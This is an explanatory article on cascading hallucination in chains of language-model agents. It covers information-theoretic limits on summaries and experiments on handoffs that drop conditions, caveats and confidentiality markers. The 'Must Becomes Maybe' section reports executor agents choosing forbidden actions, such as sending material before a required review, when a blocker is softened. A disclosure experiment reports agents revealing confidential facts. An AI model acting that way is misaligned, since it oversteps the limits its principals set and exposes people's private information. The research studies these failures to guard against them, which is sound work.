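# Cascading hallucination between chained language-model agents: how errors in a summary spread while benchmark scores stay the same

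## A summarising agent, a drafting agent and the text that passes between them

Cascading hallucination is a failure in chained language models. One model makes an unsupported statement or leaves out something that matters, and a second model builds on that text, carrying the mistake into the finished work. A language model is a program that generates text. It becomes an agent when developers give it a task with several steps, often with tools such as web search or file access. The simplest chain has two agents. A summarising agent condenses a large body of documents, messages and tool results (the source record), and a drafting agent writes the final document from the summary. The handoff is where one agent's output becomes the other agent's input.

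### What each agent receives and returns

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) models this arrangement as X → Z → Y, where X is the source record, Z the summary and Y the final output. A "compressor" model produces the summary with probability p(z | x), and a "predictor" model produces the output with probability p(y | z). The predictor does not receive the source record, so anything it writes about X comes from either the summary or its training. In the paper's experiments, the compressor also sees the user's question and can select relevant material. A summarising agent cannot do this if it runs before anyone has decided what the draft is for.

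Developers have good reasons to keep the source record away from the drafting agent. Large records exceed a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Models also handle very long inputs less reliably than short ones (known as context rot), and every token costs money. He and colleagues built a simplified research system in which small compressors, of 3 billion parameters, condensed the material for a larger model. The system kept 99% of a leading model's accuracy for 26% of the fees.

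The drafting agent has little basis for judging the text it receives. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe the usual pattern in pipelines built with frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Each agent gets only the previous agent's text, with no source documents, no record of where a claim came from and no confidence score. A sentence that the summarising agent copied correctly therefore looks the same as one that it garbled.

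### Where such chains run now

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this pattern when its main agent delegates a search to a sub-agent, a separate instance with its own conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the sub-agent's final message returns to the main agent. A research sub-agent may explore dozens of files, but the main agent receives a concise summary. Anthropic presents this as a benefit because the files would otherwise fill up the main conversation.

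Coding agents run into the same limit within one long task. To let an agent continue, compaction replaces its working history with a summary written by a model. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns of a conversation. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, gives an example of a long coding task that triggers compaction at 200,000 tokens. The process nominally involves one agent, but it has the structure of a chain because the agent writes a summary and then works from it. An operator using OpenAI's service cannot read the text passed on, because OpenAI encrypts the compacted item and describes it as opaque.

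Coding agents can recover some of the context they lose. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have to rediscover lost context in later turns, which takes extra tokens and time. A drafting agent without access to the files cannot do this.

*Debugging multi-agent AI*, a blog post from the software monitoring company Sentry, gives a first-hand account of a system close to document drafting. Its author built one agent to argue for a technical proposal and another to argue against it. A third agent, the Synthesizer, writes a balanced analysis from the two finished briefs and never sees the search results behind them. The system is a developer's own demonstration, and Sentry sells tools for the problem the post describes, but text passes between the agents in the way this section examines.

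### An invented example: the contract letter

In an invented example, a company wants to end a supply contract. A summarising agent reads the several-hundred-page contract file and produces a one-page summary. A drafting agent, which has only the summary and its instruction, writes the termination letter to the supplier.

| Point | Contract file | Summary | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | Ends the contract after 60 days |
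| Authority to give notice | "only with board approval" | No mention | No mention of the board, or a line stating that the signatory has full authority |
| Amount owed to the supplier | $2.4 million, "unaudited estimate" | $2.4 million | Promises to pay $2.4 million |

The notice period and the amount in the letter match the summary exactly, so a manager who compares the two documents will find nothing wrong with either detail. The problem shows only when someone checks them against the contract.

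### Faithfulness, factuality and omission

Writers on language models use "hallucination" loosely. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to fluent responses that contain unsupported and factually incorrect claims. These are different faults, and a claim passed along a chain can have one without the other.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness and factuality errors for systems of several agents. A faithfulness error is a claim that the material given to the agent contradicts or does not support. This material includes the agent's instructions, messages from earlier agents, tool outputs and any retrieved documents. A factuality error is a claim that is false, whatever the agent was given. A claim can be both kinds of error. To judge factuality in experiments, Xie and colleagues use a reference that the task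 specifies, such as a dataset's correct answers or verified tool output.

In the contract letter, the summarising agent's input is the contract, so "60 days" is a faithfulness error because it contradicts that input. It is also a factuality error because it is false of the contract. The drafting agent's input is the summary, so when it repeats "60 days" it makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error. A test that compares the letter with the drafting agent's input will miss the mistake.

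An omission is information in the source record that the drafting agent needed but the summary left out. What counts as an omission depends on the task. Leaving out the clause on pallet sizes is not an omission if the agent is drafting a termination letter, but it might make the summary useless for a letter about deliveries.

An omission makes no claim, so it cannot itself be false. If a summary gives the correct 90 days but drops the board condition, a checker could still find support in the contract for every sentence. The false statement appears later, if the drafting agent fills the gap with a sentence typical of termination letters, saying that the signatory has full authority. The Sentry post mentions this mechanism in passing, saying that a specialist agent hallucinates what is missing when the coordinating agent gives it too little context. Omissions were common among the compressors'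 errors studied by He and colleagues, who classed 30.4% as missing details or partial information and a further 33.3% as summaries with no answer in them.

The summary makes two errors in reporting the amount owed. Dropping the words "unaudited estimate" is an omission, because the drafting agent needed them to write a letter that promises payment. Stating the figure without them is also a faithfulness error, because it implies more certainty than the contract file supports. A check that compared only numbers would miss both errors, since $2.4 million appears in both the file and the summary.

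### When an error becomes a cascade

An error in the summary doesn't harm the draft if the drafting agent ignores or rejects it. Xie and colleagues therefore check whether a later agent has adopted the error. They count it as adopted if the agent's output logically entails the false claim, or if the agent's conclusion would fail were the claim removed from its input. The second condition catches errors that the output doesn't state. For example, a letter might give only a final date, with no mention of a 60-day period, and still depend on the wrong number.

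Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with a company report in which a research agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. From this figure, an analyst agent calculates a false annual rise of 8.3%, which a writer agent attributes without basis to supply-chain disruption. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents, then approves the reasoning.

A drafting agent can misread a correct summary, so not every wrong draft results from a cascade. The annotation rules of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long data analyses, offer a practical way to tell the difference. A step counts as a "cascade error" only if it is reasonable given what it inherited, the inherited result was already wrong, and correcting that result would probably fix the step. Checking the last condition for the contract letter means restoring "90 days" to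 the summary and running the drafting agent again.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, a single-author preprint, gives a formal definition for systems that retrieve documents and reason over them in stages. It has four conditions:

- A stage produces output that contains a factual error.
- The system passes that output on as valid context.
- The next stage produces something coherent with this context but factually incorrect.
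- The size of the error, as measured against the truth, stays the same or grows.

The notice period meets these conditions, but the missing board approval does not, at least at the handoff, because the summary contains no factual error on that point. These conditions are too narrow for a chain that summarises and then drafts, where a cascading hallucination is better understood as an unsupported claim or an omission by one agent that later agents accept and build on.

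### Origin of the name

The term "cascading hallucinations" dates from at least 2023. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) attributed logical inconsistencies in agent systems to "cascading hallucinations caused by naively chaining LLMs", and they kept the wording in the abstract they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They compared free conversation between agents to the children's game of telephone, and had their own agents exchange structured documents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, later claimed to introduce the term in the December 2025 version of *Agentic AI* (2025), its list of threats to agent systems.

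OWASP brought the idea into security practice as threat T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks". Despite the title, OWASP's explanation does not require an attacker. An agent produces inaccurate information, and memory, tool use or exchanges with other agents then reinforce it. The threat also covers a single agent that reinforces its own earlier mistake through self-critique or recall. Singh and Pawar, who prefer the image of a snowball, state explicitly that agents can produce the effect without an adversary, by following their instructions faithfully. According to SC Media, OWASP's wider category of "cascading failures" covers any initial defect that grows to affect the whole system.

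### Silent degradation and how it begins

A chain can produce cascades at a steady rate from its first day. Operators have a harder problem when the rate rises and the usual test results don't show it.

Those results generally come from per-agent benchmarks, which are fixed tests that score one agent alone on inputs from outside the live chain. For the summarising agent, the benchmark might be a set of documents with questions that a good summary should answer, and for the drafting agent, a set of clean briefs with a marking scheme. End-to-end quality is how good the final draft is when judged against the source record and the task. Silent degradation is a fall in end-to-end quality that no per-agent benchmark shows. Mishra's explanation is that each step remains consistent with the corrupted input it received, so a check on that step alone passes.

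Errors can increase unnoticed when an operator replaces an agent. Suppose the company installs a newer summarising agent that writes tidier summaries but drops conditions such as board approval more often. The benchmark has few questions about conditions, so the agent's score holds or rises while the letters get worse. Replacing the drafting agent carries a similar risk, because a new model may fill gaps in the same summaries more confidently than the old one did. He and colleagues point out that developers who swap components have no principled way to tell which one needs work without testing the combinations again. Shorter summaries are not a reliable warning of errors either. In their tests, a compressor with 7 billion parameters was 4.6 times more concise than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and 1.6 times more accurate.

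It can also begin when no agent changes but the incoming material does. The contract files might get longer, or start to include amendments that contradict the main text. A benchmark with fixed inputs cannot detect this, because neither the agent nor the test has changed. Cim and colleagues measured how input length alone affects summaries, using four models of between 8 and 120 billion parameters. The summaries averaged 47.9% of the original length for inputs of about 2,000 tokens, and 3.1% for inputs of about 98,000. Because long files contain repetition, the share of useful information kept does not necessarily fall as much. Still, an operator whose files grow from a few pages to well over a hundred is asking the same agent to discard far more text.

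A Sentry post describes a small example of this. The system worked well in testing, but the Synthesizer's analyses later became one-sided. The cause was a web search two steps earlier, which returned a single generic result to the agent arguing against the proposal, while the agent arguing for it was getting three or four data points per query. The log showed every step as "ok". The post has no before-and-after measurements, so it shows how such a fault can arise but gives little evidence of how common it is.

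An operator has a better chance of noticing a problem when the summarising agent is replaced than when the contract files change gradually. The company knows the date of the replacement, and can run the old and new agents on the same files and compare the letters. A gradual change has no such date, and may go on for months before anyone thinks to look.

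## How the summary limits what the drafting agent can know

Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one message reveals about another, sets an exact limit on what a drafting agent can learn about the source record (X) when it writes the draft (Y) from the summary (Z) alone.

### The data-processing inequality

Entropy, written H(X), measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), is the amount by which reading the summary reduces uncertainty about the source record. If the drafting agent receives nothing except the summary, the data-processing inequality holds:

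I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

The draft cannot contain more information about the source record than the summary does. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) attributes the loss to convergence, in which different messages turn into the same message. Later steps can generate new information, but none of it is about the original message.

Suppose half of a company's supply contracts require board approval for termination and half do not. The summarising agent writes only "90 days' notice" for both kinds. Each contract file shows whether approval is required, which is one bit of information, and the summary loses all of it. A drafting agent that always says the signatory has full authority will be right in half of its letters. It can be right about a particular contract by luck, but a more capable model with the same summary would do no better on average.

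Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the inequality into a limit on errors. Let A be the correct answer. Because the summary Z comes from the source record X, H(A | Z) ≥ H(A | X), so a reader of the summary is left with at least as much uncertainty about A as a reader of the record. The lowest error rate the summary's reader can achieve is also at least as high. To prove this, they show that a reader with the whole record could write the same summary and follow the drafting agent's rule, which would give the same error rate. Using the rest of the record might lower it.

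### Other routes to the missing information

The inequality in this form no longer sets the limit if the drafting agent has another source of information about the record, such as its training. Let W stand for this background knowledge. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a conditional form of the inequality that covers this case. In the notation used here, it is I(X; Y | W) ≤ I(X; Z | W). This means that, for someone who already knows W, the draft reveals no more about the source record than the summary does. A drafting agent may have learned in training that supply contracts often require board approval, and it could add a warning to that effect, but it cannot determine whether this contract requires it. If the record is a famous company's annual report, however, the training data may contain the missing figure.

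Tools and links to the source record are more dependable. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to rounds of model output and proves that adding a message with direct access to the evidence never lowers the mutual information. The mutual information rises whenever the message contains something the earlier output lacked. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools among the conditions under which multi-agent systems can get around the limit. However, a tool has to reach the right material, and a web search, for example, will not reveal a clause in a private contract.

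The drafting agent can also question the summarising agent. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a predictor with 405 billion parameters queried a 3-billion-parameter compressor over three rounds. The second round increased the estimated information about the document, and the third added nothing.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, used a synthetic lookup task to measure how much it helps when one agent requests information before another sends it. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no decisions, and the other knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when the request came first. When the agent with the table instead sent as many entries as would fit, without knowing the request, they answered 74 correctly. The advantage disappeared when a more compact code let the whole table fit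 into one message.

An agent can answer incorrectly even when the message it receives is complete. When Chu and Shen sent the larger Qwen model a full table of 1,024 entries in compact code, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly only after they raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on what a drafting agent can learn, but the agent may learn much less.

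The same is true of a single agent reading the whole source record, so a summary can lose information and still improve the result. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, He and colleagues found that GPT-4o did up to 4 percentage points better with summaries written by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the full records. Tran and Kiela found a related effect when they corrupted the material given to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single agent did better than a sequence of agents, but the sequence did better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but never reversed it.

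### Estimating how much a summary keeps

Nobody can calculate the mutual information between a long document and its summary exactly, because doing so would require the probability of each summary across all possible documents. He and colleagues estimate it from a sample. They take N documents, generate M summaries of each, and compare how probable each summary is given its own document with how probable it is given the average document:

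Î(X; Z) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log( (1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ) ) ]

Here zᵢⱼ is the j-th summary of document xᵢ, and a language model supplies the probabilities. He and colleagues condition every term on a question, Q, because their compressors also see it, and they report I(X; Z | Q). They found that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters could assign high probabilities to nonsense, so for most of the work they took the probabilities from a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model of a different family. Changing this model moved all the estimates up or down by a fixed amount but did not affect the trends.

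Three invented contracts, each with one summary, illustrate the calculation. Contracts A and B have a 90-day notice period, but only A requires board approval. Contract C has a 30-day notice period.

| Summary | Probability given A | Probability given B | Probability given C | Average | Own contract ÷ average | Log, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90 days", from A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.415 |
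| "90 days", from B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.415 |
| "30 days", from C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

The mean of the last column is 0.61 bits. The estimate is low because the summaries of contracts A and B are identical, so they don't help distinguish the two.

The estimate cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of documents, so the ceiling for three contracts is 1.585 bits. The average in the formula includes the summary's probability given its own document, so the average is at least 1/N of that probability and the ratio cannot exceed N. He and colleagues used 20 documents with 20 summaries of each for most of their estimates, which put the ceiling at about 4.3 bits (3.0 in the natural logarithms they use), although a single LongHealth record runs to more than 5,000 words. A summary can reach the ceiling just by containing enough to distinguish its document from the other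 19. The estimator must understate any true value above the ceiling, although He and colleagues call it unbiased.

A summary containing only the supplier's name would score very well on this measure. Suppose each summary in the example is just a name, with a probability of 0.4 given the right contract and 0.001 given either of the others. The estimate rises to 1.578 bits, almost the maximum, yet the drafting agent has neither the notice period nor the approval rule. High mutual information shows that a summary is specific to its document, but not that it kept what the task needs. Instructing the compressor to select material for a question makes relevance more likely, but the estimator does not measure relevance.

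He and colleagues derive two further measures. The rate, R = I(X; Z | Q) / L, is the estimate divided by the summary's length in tokens. If the summaries in the table average five tokens, their rate is about 0.12 bits per token. Distortion is one minus the accuracy of the final answers. They expect distortion to fall as the rate rises until it reaches a floor, D₀, which reflects factors such as marking errors and the predictor's limits. They fit the curve D(R) = C e^(−bR) + D₀, whose shape comes from the theory of Gaussian data, and they acknowledge that text from language models does not follow that distribution.

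### Results on five datasets

LongHealth contains questions about 20 synthetic patients, FinanceBench about company filings, and QASPER about research papers. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers for all three. For WildChat (chat logs) and FineWeb (web pages), He and colleagues instead measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the reference answer a higher probability. The main compressors came from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families. Each experiment used five random seeds, except those on QASPER, which used three.

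On LongHealth, enlarging the Qwen-2.5 compressor to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12%. On FinanceBench, enlarging the predictor raised accuracy by no more than 1%. In their introduction, He and colleagues give the compressor's starting size as 1 billion parameters, but the smallest Qwen-2.5 compressor they list for these tests has 1.5 billion.

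These figures suggest improving the summarising agent first, but the comparison is uneven because the compressor started small, where extra size helps most, while the predictor was already large. Accuracy also rose as predictors grew from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion, and only then levelled off. A regression covering predictors from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters better supports the conclusion. In that regression, the compressor's model family mattered most, then the compressor's size, then the predictor's size.

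He and colleagues also report a strong correlation (r = −0.84, R² = 0.71), which they describe in their introduction as a link between information rate and both performance and perplexity. But the correlation is between perplexity and total mutual information, not bits per token, and they measured it only for Llama compressors on FineWeb questions whose answers appear in the text. The result does not establish an equally close relationship for patient records, financial filings or contract letters.

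Unlike these tests, drafting usually means satisfying many requirements at once, and these may not have been listed when the summarising agent runs. FineWeb offers some evidence, since its tasks include writing an email to a colleague about a web page. General summaries tended to give lower perplexity on such writing tasks than summaries made for a specific question. But perplexity against a reference text does not measure whether the email's claims are true.

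In the test closest to real drafting, He and colleagues ran their simplified research system on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for research reports. The predictor planned eight web searches and wrote its report from the compressors' summaries of the results. With GPT-4o as predictor and a 14-billion-parameter compressor, the reports scored 2.3% higher than those GPT-4o wrote from the uncompressed search results, at 28.1% of the cost. Larger predictors consistently improved the scores in this test. The scores measured comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, so a readable report built on a wrong summary could still do well.

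Most of the models date from 2024, and the compressors were small by current standards. He et al. ran only preliminary tests on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Newer summarising agents may make fewer and different errors, but the inequality would still apply to them because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Three kinds of compressor error

He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three groups and gave an example of each from LongHealth.

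| Error in the summary | Share of errors | Question | Source record | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 36.3% | When did doctors first diagnose the patient's heart disease? | A heart attack in 1989 | October 1995 |
| No answer | 33.3% | Which heart procedure did he have in May 1995? | A stent, listed under "Other Diagnoses" | An account of a hospital stay in March 2020 |
| Missing detail | 30.4% | Where had the patient's cancer spread? | Brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone | Some of the sites, and "multiple metastases" |

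Checking each claim in the summary against the source record would catch the date of October 1995. It could pass the account of the hospital stay, which may be entirely true but useless for the question. It would also pass "multiple metastases", because the phrase is accurate. The groups with no answer or missing detail make up 63.7% of the errors, and this check catches them only if the same summary also contains a false statement. To find the gaps, the checker has to list what the task needs, find it in the source record, and then look for it in the summary.

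Question answering tends to expose a complete gap in the summary. When the summary left out the heart procedure, the predictor returned "None". A termination letter has no field for board approval, so a missing approval requirement is much easier to overlook. Rules and caveats like this are especially easy to lose in a summary.

A summary can also be accurate but leave out what the next agent needs. Chu and Shen illustrate this with an order for a connector that comes in two equally likely types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each can correctly report a 50% chance of a match, but they can't tell whether the types match from these two reports, only by sharing the types themselves. In a fuller version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct predictions, even for models whose probabilities were exact, while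 passing on the underlying specifications gave 60. A summarising agent takes a similar risk if it replaces the contract's termination clause with a verdict such as "termination looks straightforward".

The gaps may also change from one run to the next. Cim and colleagues summarised the same input ten times with each of four models. At about 4,000 tokens of input, the average similarity between summaries ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, depending on the model, on a scale where 1 means the same content. At about 96,000 tokens, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. Their measure compares general meaning and doesn't count lost facts, but the results suggest that testing one summary of a long contract file reveals little about what the next will leave out.

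### Loss that no summarising agent can avoid

Better models could prevent many of these errors. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors would remain with an ideal summariser. The paper treats compaction as a game in which an algorithm reduces an agent's history to a message of at most B bits. A reader then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone.

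Computer scientists study an equivalent problem called one-way communication. Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice, who doesn't know the question, sends Bob a single message, from which he must answer. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen level. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the minimum size of a summary is exactly this length, for the same questions and error rate. The summariser does Alice's job and the later model does Bob's, so any summary that works is also a valid message, and any valid message works as a summary. Decades of results about such messages therefore apply to compaction.

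In one example, an agent records which outside software packages a project uses. Later, a user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list could name any package, so the summary has to preserve the entire set. For N packages chosen from U, this takes at least N log₂(U / N) bits. For 1,024 packages out of about a million (2²⁰), the minimum is 10,240 bits. An ordinary list with a 20-bit code for each package would take 20,480 bits, so even a perfect summary could save no more than half. A long contract file poses the same difficulty if any of its conditions might matter later and none can be worked out from the others.

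Some compaction methods keep selected passages and delete the rest, while others write new text. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case in which selecting passages takes far more space than writing new text. The task is to record exactly which of n known items are present. A written message can use one bit per possible item, which is 256 bits when n is 256. A method that can only keep or delete the items themselves needs n log₂ n bits, which is 2,048 bits for the same n.

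The minimum summary sizes apply to any reader, including future models, but a language model may be unable to write or interpret a summary of the ideal size. The proofs cover only one round of compaction and assume that whoever chooses the questions has not seen the summary. An agent that compacts its history repeatedly works from its earlier summaries, so it can only lose more information. An operator can reduce the minimum size by narrowing the set of possible questions, for example by telling the summarising agent that the draft will be a termination letter.

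Tirmazi and colleagues checked this theory against a deployed service, Anthropic's compaction endpoint running Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses (about 500,000 tokens) in the conversation and stated in the compaction prompt that they would later ask only whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked 200 questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses from the list. The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, the error rate was 2%.

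The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address, so some loss was unavoidable. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items belong to a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time in the same space. The model instead described general features of the list, such as its many fake PayPal pages, and wrote in the summaries that it could not store every entry. Tirmazi and colleagues caution that they tested one service and one model on one kind of question, and a list of arbitrary addresses is much harder to condense than ordinary prose.

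## Rules, caveats and uncertainty that summaries leave out

A contract summary can keep every name, date and amount but lose the words that govern how the drafting agent may use them, such as conditions ("only with board approval"), limits on who may read something, and signs of doubt ("unaudited estimate"). Experiments from 2026 suggest that summarising agents drop or soften such words more often than ordinary facts, although much of the evidence comes from short, invented tasks.

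### Requirements that turn into advice

Suppose a contract makes board approval a condition of giving notice, but the summarising agent writes "Board approval to follow". The summary presents approval as paperwork for later, which is a faithfulness error. Searching the summary for "board" would not catch the error, because the word is there.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of weakening on invented office tasks. Each task contains a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. In one, an employee wants to send a document outside the company before a deadline, but it has not passed a security review. A first model call reads the full record and identifies the blocker. A second writes the handoff, and a third, the executor, reads it and picks an action from a fixed list without seeing the policy. The first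 call identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any later loss happened at the handoff.

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields, z = (s, q, o, f). For the termination letter, these would be the order to stop (send no notice), the unmet prerequisite (board approval), the authority that can resolve it (the board) and a permitted alternative (ask the board first). A handoff preserves the blocker if it still makes the forbidden action depend on the prerequisite, and deactivates it if it weakens or loses that link.

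In the control runs, the handoff passed on the blocker directly. The other handoffs, matched to the controls by task and model, were rewritten in five ways: compressing the text, putting a plan or deadline ahead of the blocker, repeating that the risk is low or that everyone agrees, leaving the approval question to the next agent, and citing a similar case as a precedent. The permissions in the source record never changed. The table shows selected results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

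| Handoff | Runs | Blocker preserved | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy (control) | 120 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Deadline placed first | 120 | 65.8% | 34.2% (33.3–36.1) | 28.3% (25.0–31.7) |
| Summary of ownership | 120 | 65.8% | 34.2% (31.3–37.1) | 30.8% (27.8–34.4) |
| Similar case cited as precedent | 120 | 61.7% | 38.3% (32.4–44.4) | 24.2% (20.8–27.8) |
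| Approval left to the next agent | 120 | 23.3% | 76.7% (70.0–82.3) | 60.8% (56.0–65.7) |
| Compression over several steps | 72 | 2.8% | 97.2% (93.3–100) | 31.9% (25.0–37.5) |

The 65.8% figure means that the blocker was still treated as binding in 79 of 120 handoffs. It does not measure how many facts survived or how many final actions were acceptable. The intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they understate the uncertainty from differences between models, which were large. Across all conditions, Qwen3.5-397B deactivated 16.2% of blockers, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro with reasoning off deactivated 70.4%. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 without reasoning deactivated only 2.9%.

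These rates don't show how often an ordinary summary weakens a requirement, because most of the conditions pushed the writer to weaken it. A separate test of compression, with 48 runs per procedure, comes closer to measuring this. A light summary deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. A "normal handoff", which simulated two steps of summarising, deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs. The procedures also differed in format and framing, so the extra step may not explain the difference.

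The executor's instructions also affect the last column. Under them, the executor had to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that ignored a softened requirement was partly following instructions. When Sun and colleagues gave two executors the same 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Telling the executors to check for visible authorisation cut this to 1.6%, with the handoffs unchanged. A drafting agent can therefore produce an acceptable letter from a damaged summary, but the summary stays damaged for any other agent that reads it.

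Restoring all four fields to those handoffs eliminated the forbidden actions, which is good evidence that omitting the fields had caused them. Another test, with 64 runs per version, restored one field at a time. Without repairs, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the unmet prerequisite lowered the rate only to 73.4%, while adding only the order to stop lowered it to zero. By analogy, "do not send notice" may be much more effective at stopping the letter than "the board has not approved termination".

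The checker that scored the handoffs relied partly on labels from the same model that wrote the handoffs. Sun and colleagues therefore asked five other models to judge 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. The majority agreed with the checker in 93% of cases on whether the blocker still worked as a blocker, but in only 65% on whether the handoff kept the responsible authority.

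### Conditions on the use of a fact

A rule can also limit who may learn something. Suppose a contract file contains an internal email, headed "for the legal team only", saying that the company has found a cheaper supplier. The summarising agent includes the news but leaves out the heading, so the drafting agent treats it as an ordinary fact and tells the current supplier.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured the loss of rules and caveats in 36 invented scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each scenario has a short transcript containing facts that the next agent needs, sensitive facts that it doesn't need, and "boundary markers" that govern how it may use the facts. The markers are limits on the audience, bans on disclosure, hedges such as "not confirmed", and ownership claims such as "Alex told me this privately".

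A judging model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, gives each marker a score sᵢ of 1 if the handoff preserves it, 0.75 if it paraphrases it, 0.35 if it weakens it and 0 if it omits it. Marker survival is the average over the set of markers M:

σ_b = (1/|M|) Σᵢ sᵢ

Fact survival, σ_op, uses the same scale. The compression ratio is ρ = 1 − |h|/|u|, where |h| and |u| are the lengths of the handoff and the transcript in tokens. The ratio is negative when the handoff is longer than the transcript. On a sample of 100 items, the judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

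For example, a 150-token extract from the contract file might contain two markers, "for the legal team only" and "unaudited estimate". A 60-token summary omits the first and reduces the second to the word "about" in "about $2.4 million". The summary removes 60% of the tokens, so the compression ratio is 0.6. The markers score 0 and 0.35, which gives a marker survival of 0.175, although fact survival could still be 1.

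Wang and colleagues compared five handoff formats and then added two strict word limits. The table shows marker survival for their two main models. Fact survival was at least 0.96 in every row.

| Handoff format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Free summary | 0.976 | 0.781 |
| Short free summary | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Free summary with an instruction to keep markers | 0.959 | 0.949 |
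| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Structured record with a field for markers | 0.938 | 0.834 |
| Limit of 40 words | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| One sentence of at most 25 words | 0.690 | 0.580 |

The transcripts averaged only 29 words, and in all five formats the average handoff was longer than its source. Handoffs became shorter than the transcripts only under word limits. With a 25-word limit, GPT-5-mini cut the transcripts by about 45% and DeepSeek by about 64%, and both models dropped many markers outright while omitting no needed facts. A third model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with marker survival of 0.557. The paper's abstract reports that survival fell from about 0.80 in free summaries to 0.57 at 25 words, which roughly fits DeepSeek's results but not GPT-5-mini's.

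A contract file of several hundred pages needs far heavier compression than this, but a one-page summary has far more room for rules than a single sentence. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. Wang and colleagues also applied their measure to 493 older test cases from PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark by other researchers. Marker survival fell to 0.28 under compression, and 41% of the handoffs kept the facts but lost much of the marking. These cases were partly synthetic too.

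Wang and colleagues also report almost no correlation between marker survival and fact survival across individual handoffs. This is weaker evidence of selective loss than it seems, because fact survival was near its maximum and so hardly varied. The direct comparison between markers and facts at 25 words is more convincing.

With the 25-word limit, audience limits such as "for the legal team only" had a survival score of about 0.81 for both models. Hedges such as "unaudited estimate" scored 0.482 for GPT-5-mini and 0.375 for DeepSeek, and ownership claims scored 0.285 and 0.075. The test included only 14 hedges and 10 ownership claims, so the exact values are uncertain, but they suggest that summaries are more likely to lose hedges and ownership claims than audience limits.

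The cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected that models treat markers as background and facts as substance, so they relabelled the same markers from "context" to "instructions". Marker survival then changed by no more than 0.072 in either direction.

A marker that survives also has to be specific enough to act on. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the next agent the sensitive fact with five strengths of warning and counted how often it disclosed the fact in 48 outputs at each strength. GPT-5-mini disclosed it 44 times with no warning, 35 times with "use discretion", 6 times with "please consider not disclosing", and twice each with a statement that the fact was confidential and with a direct ban. These counts come from matching known phrases. Using a model to detect paraphrases as well revealed more disclosures, including 44 with "use discretion", but disclosure still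 fell sharply with the stronger warnings. A contract summary that says "handle sensitively" would therefore do little to protect the email.

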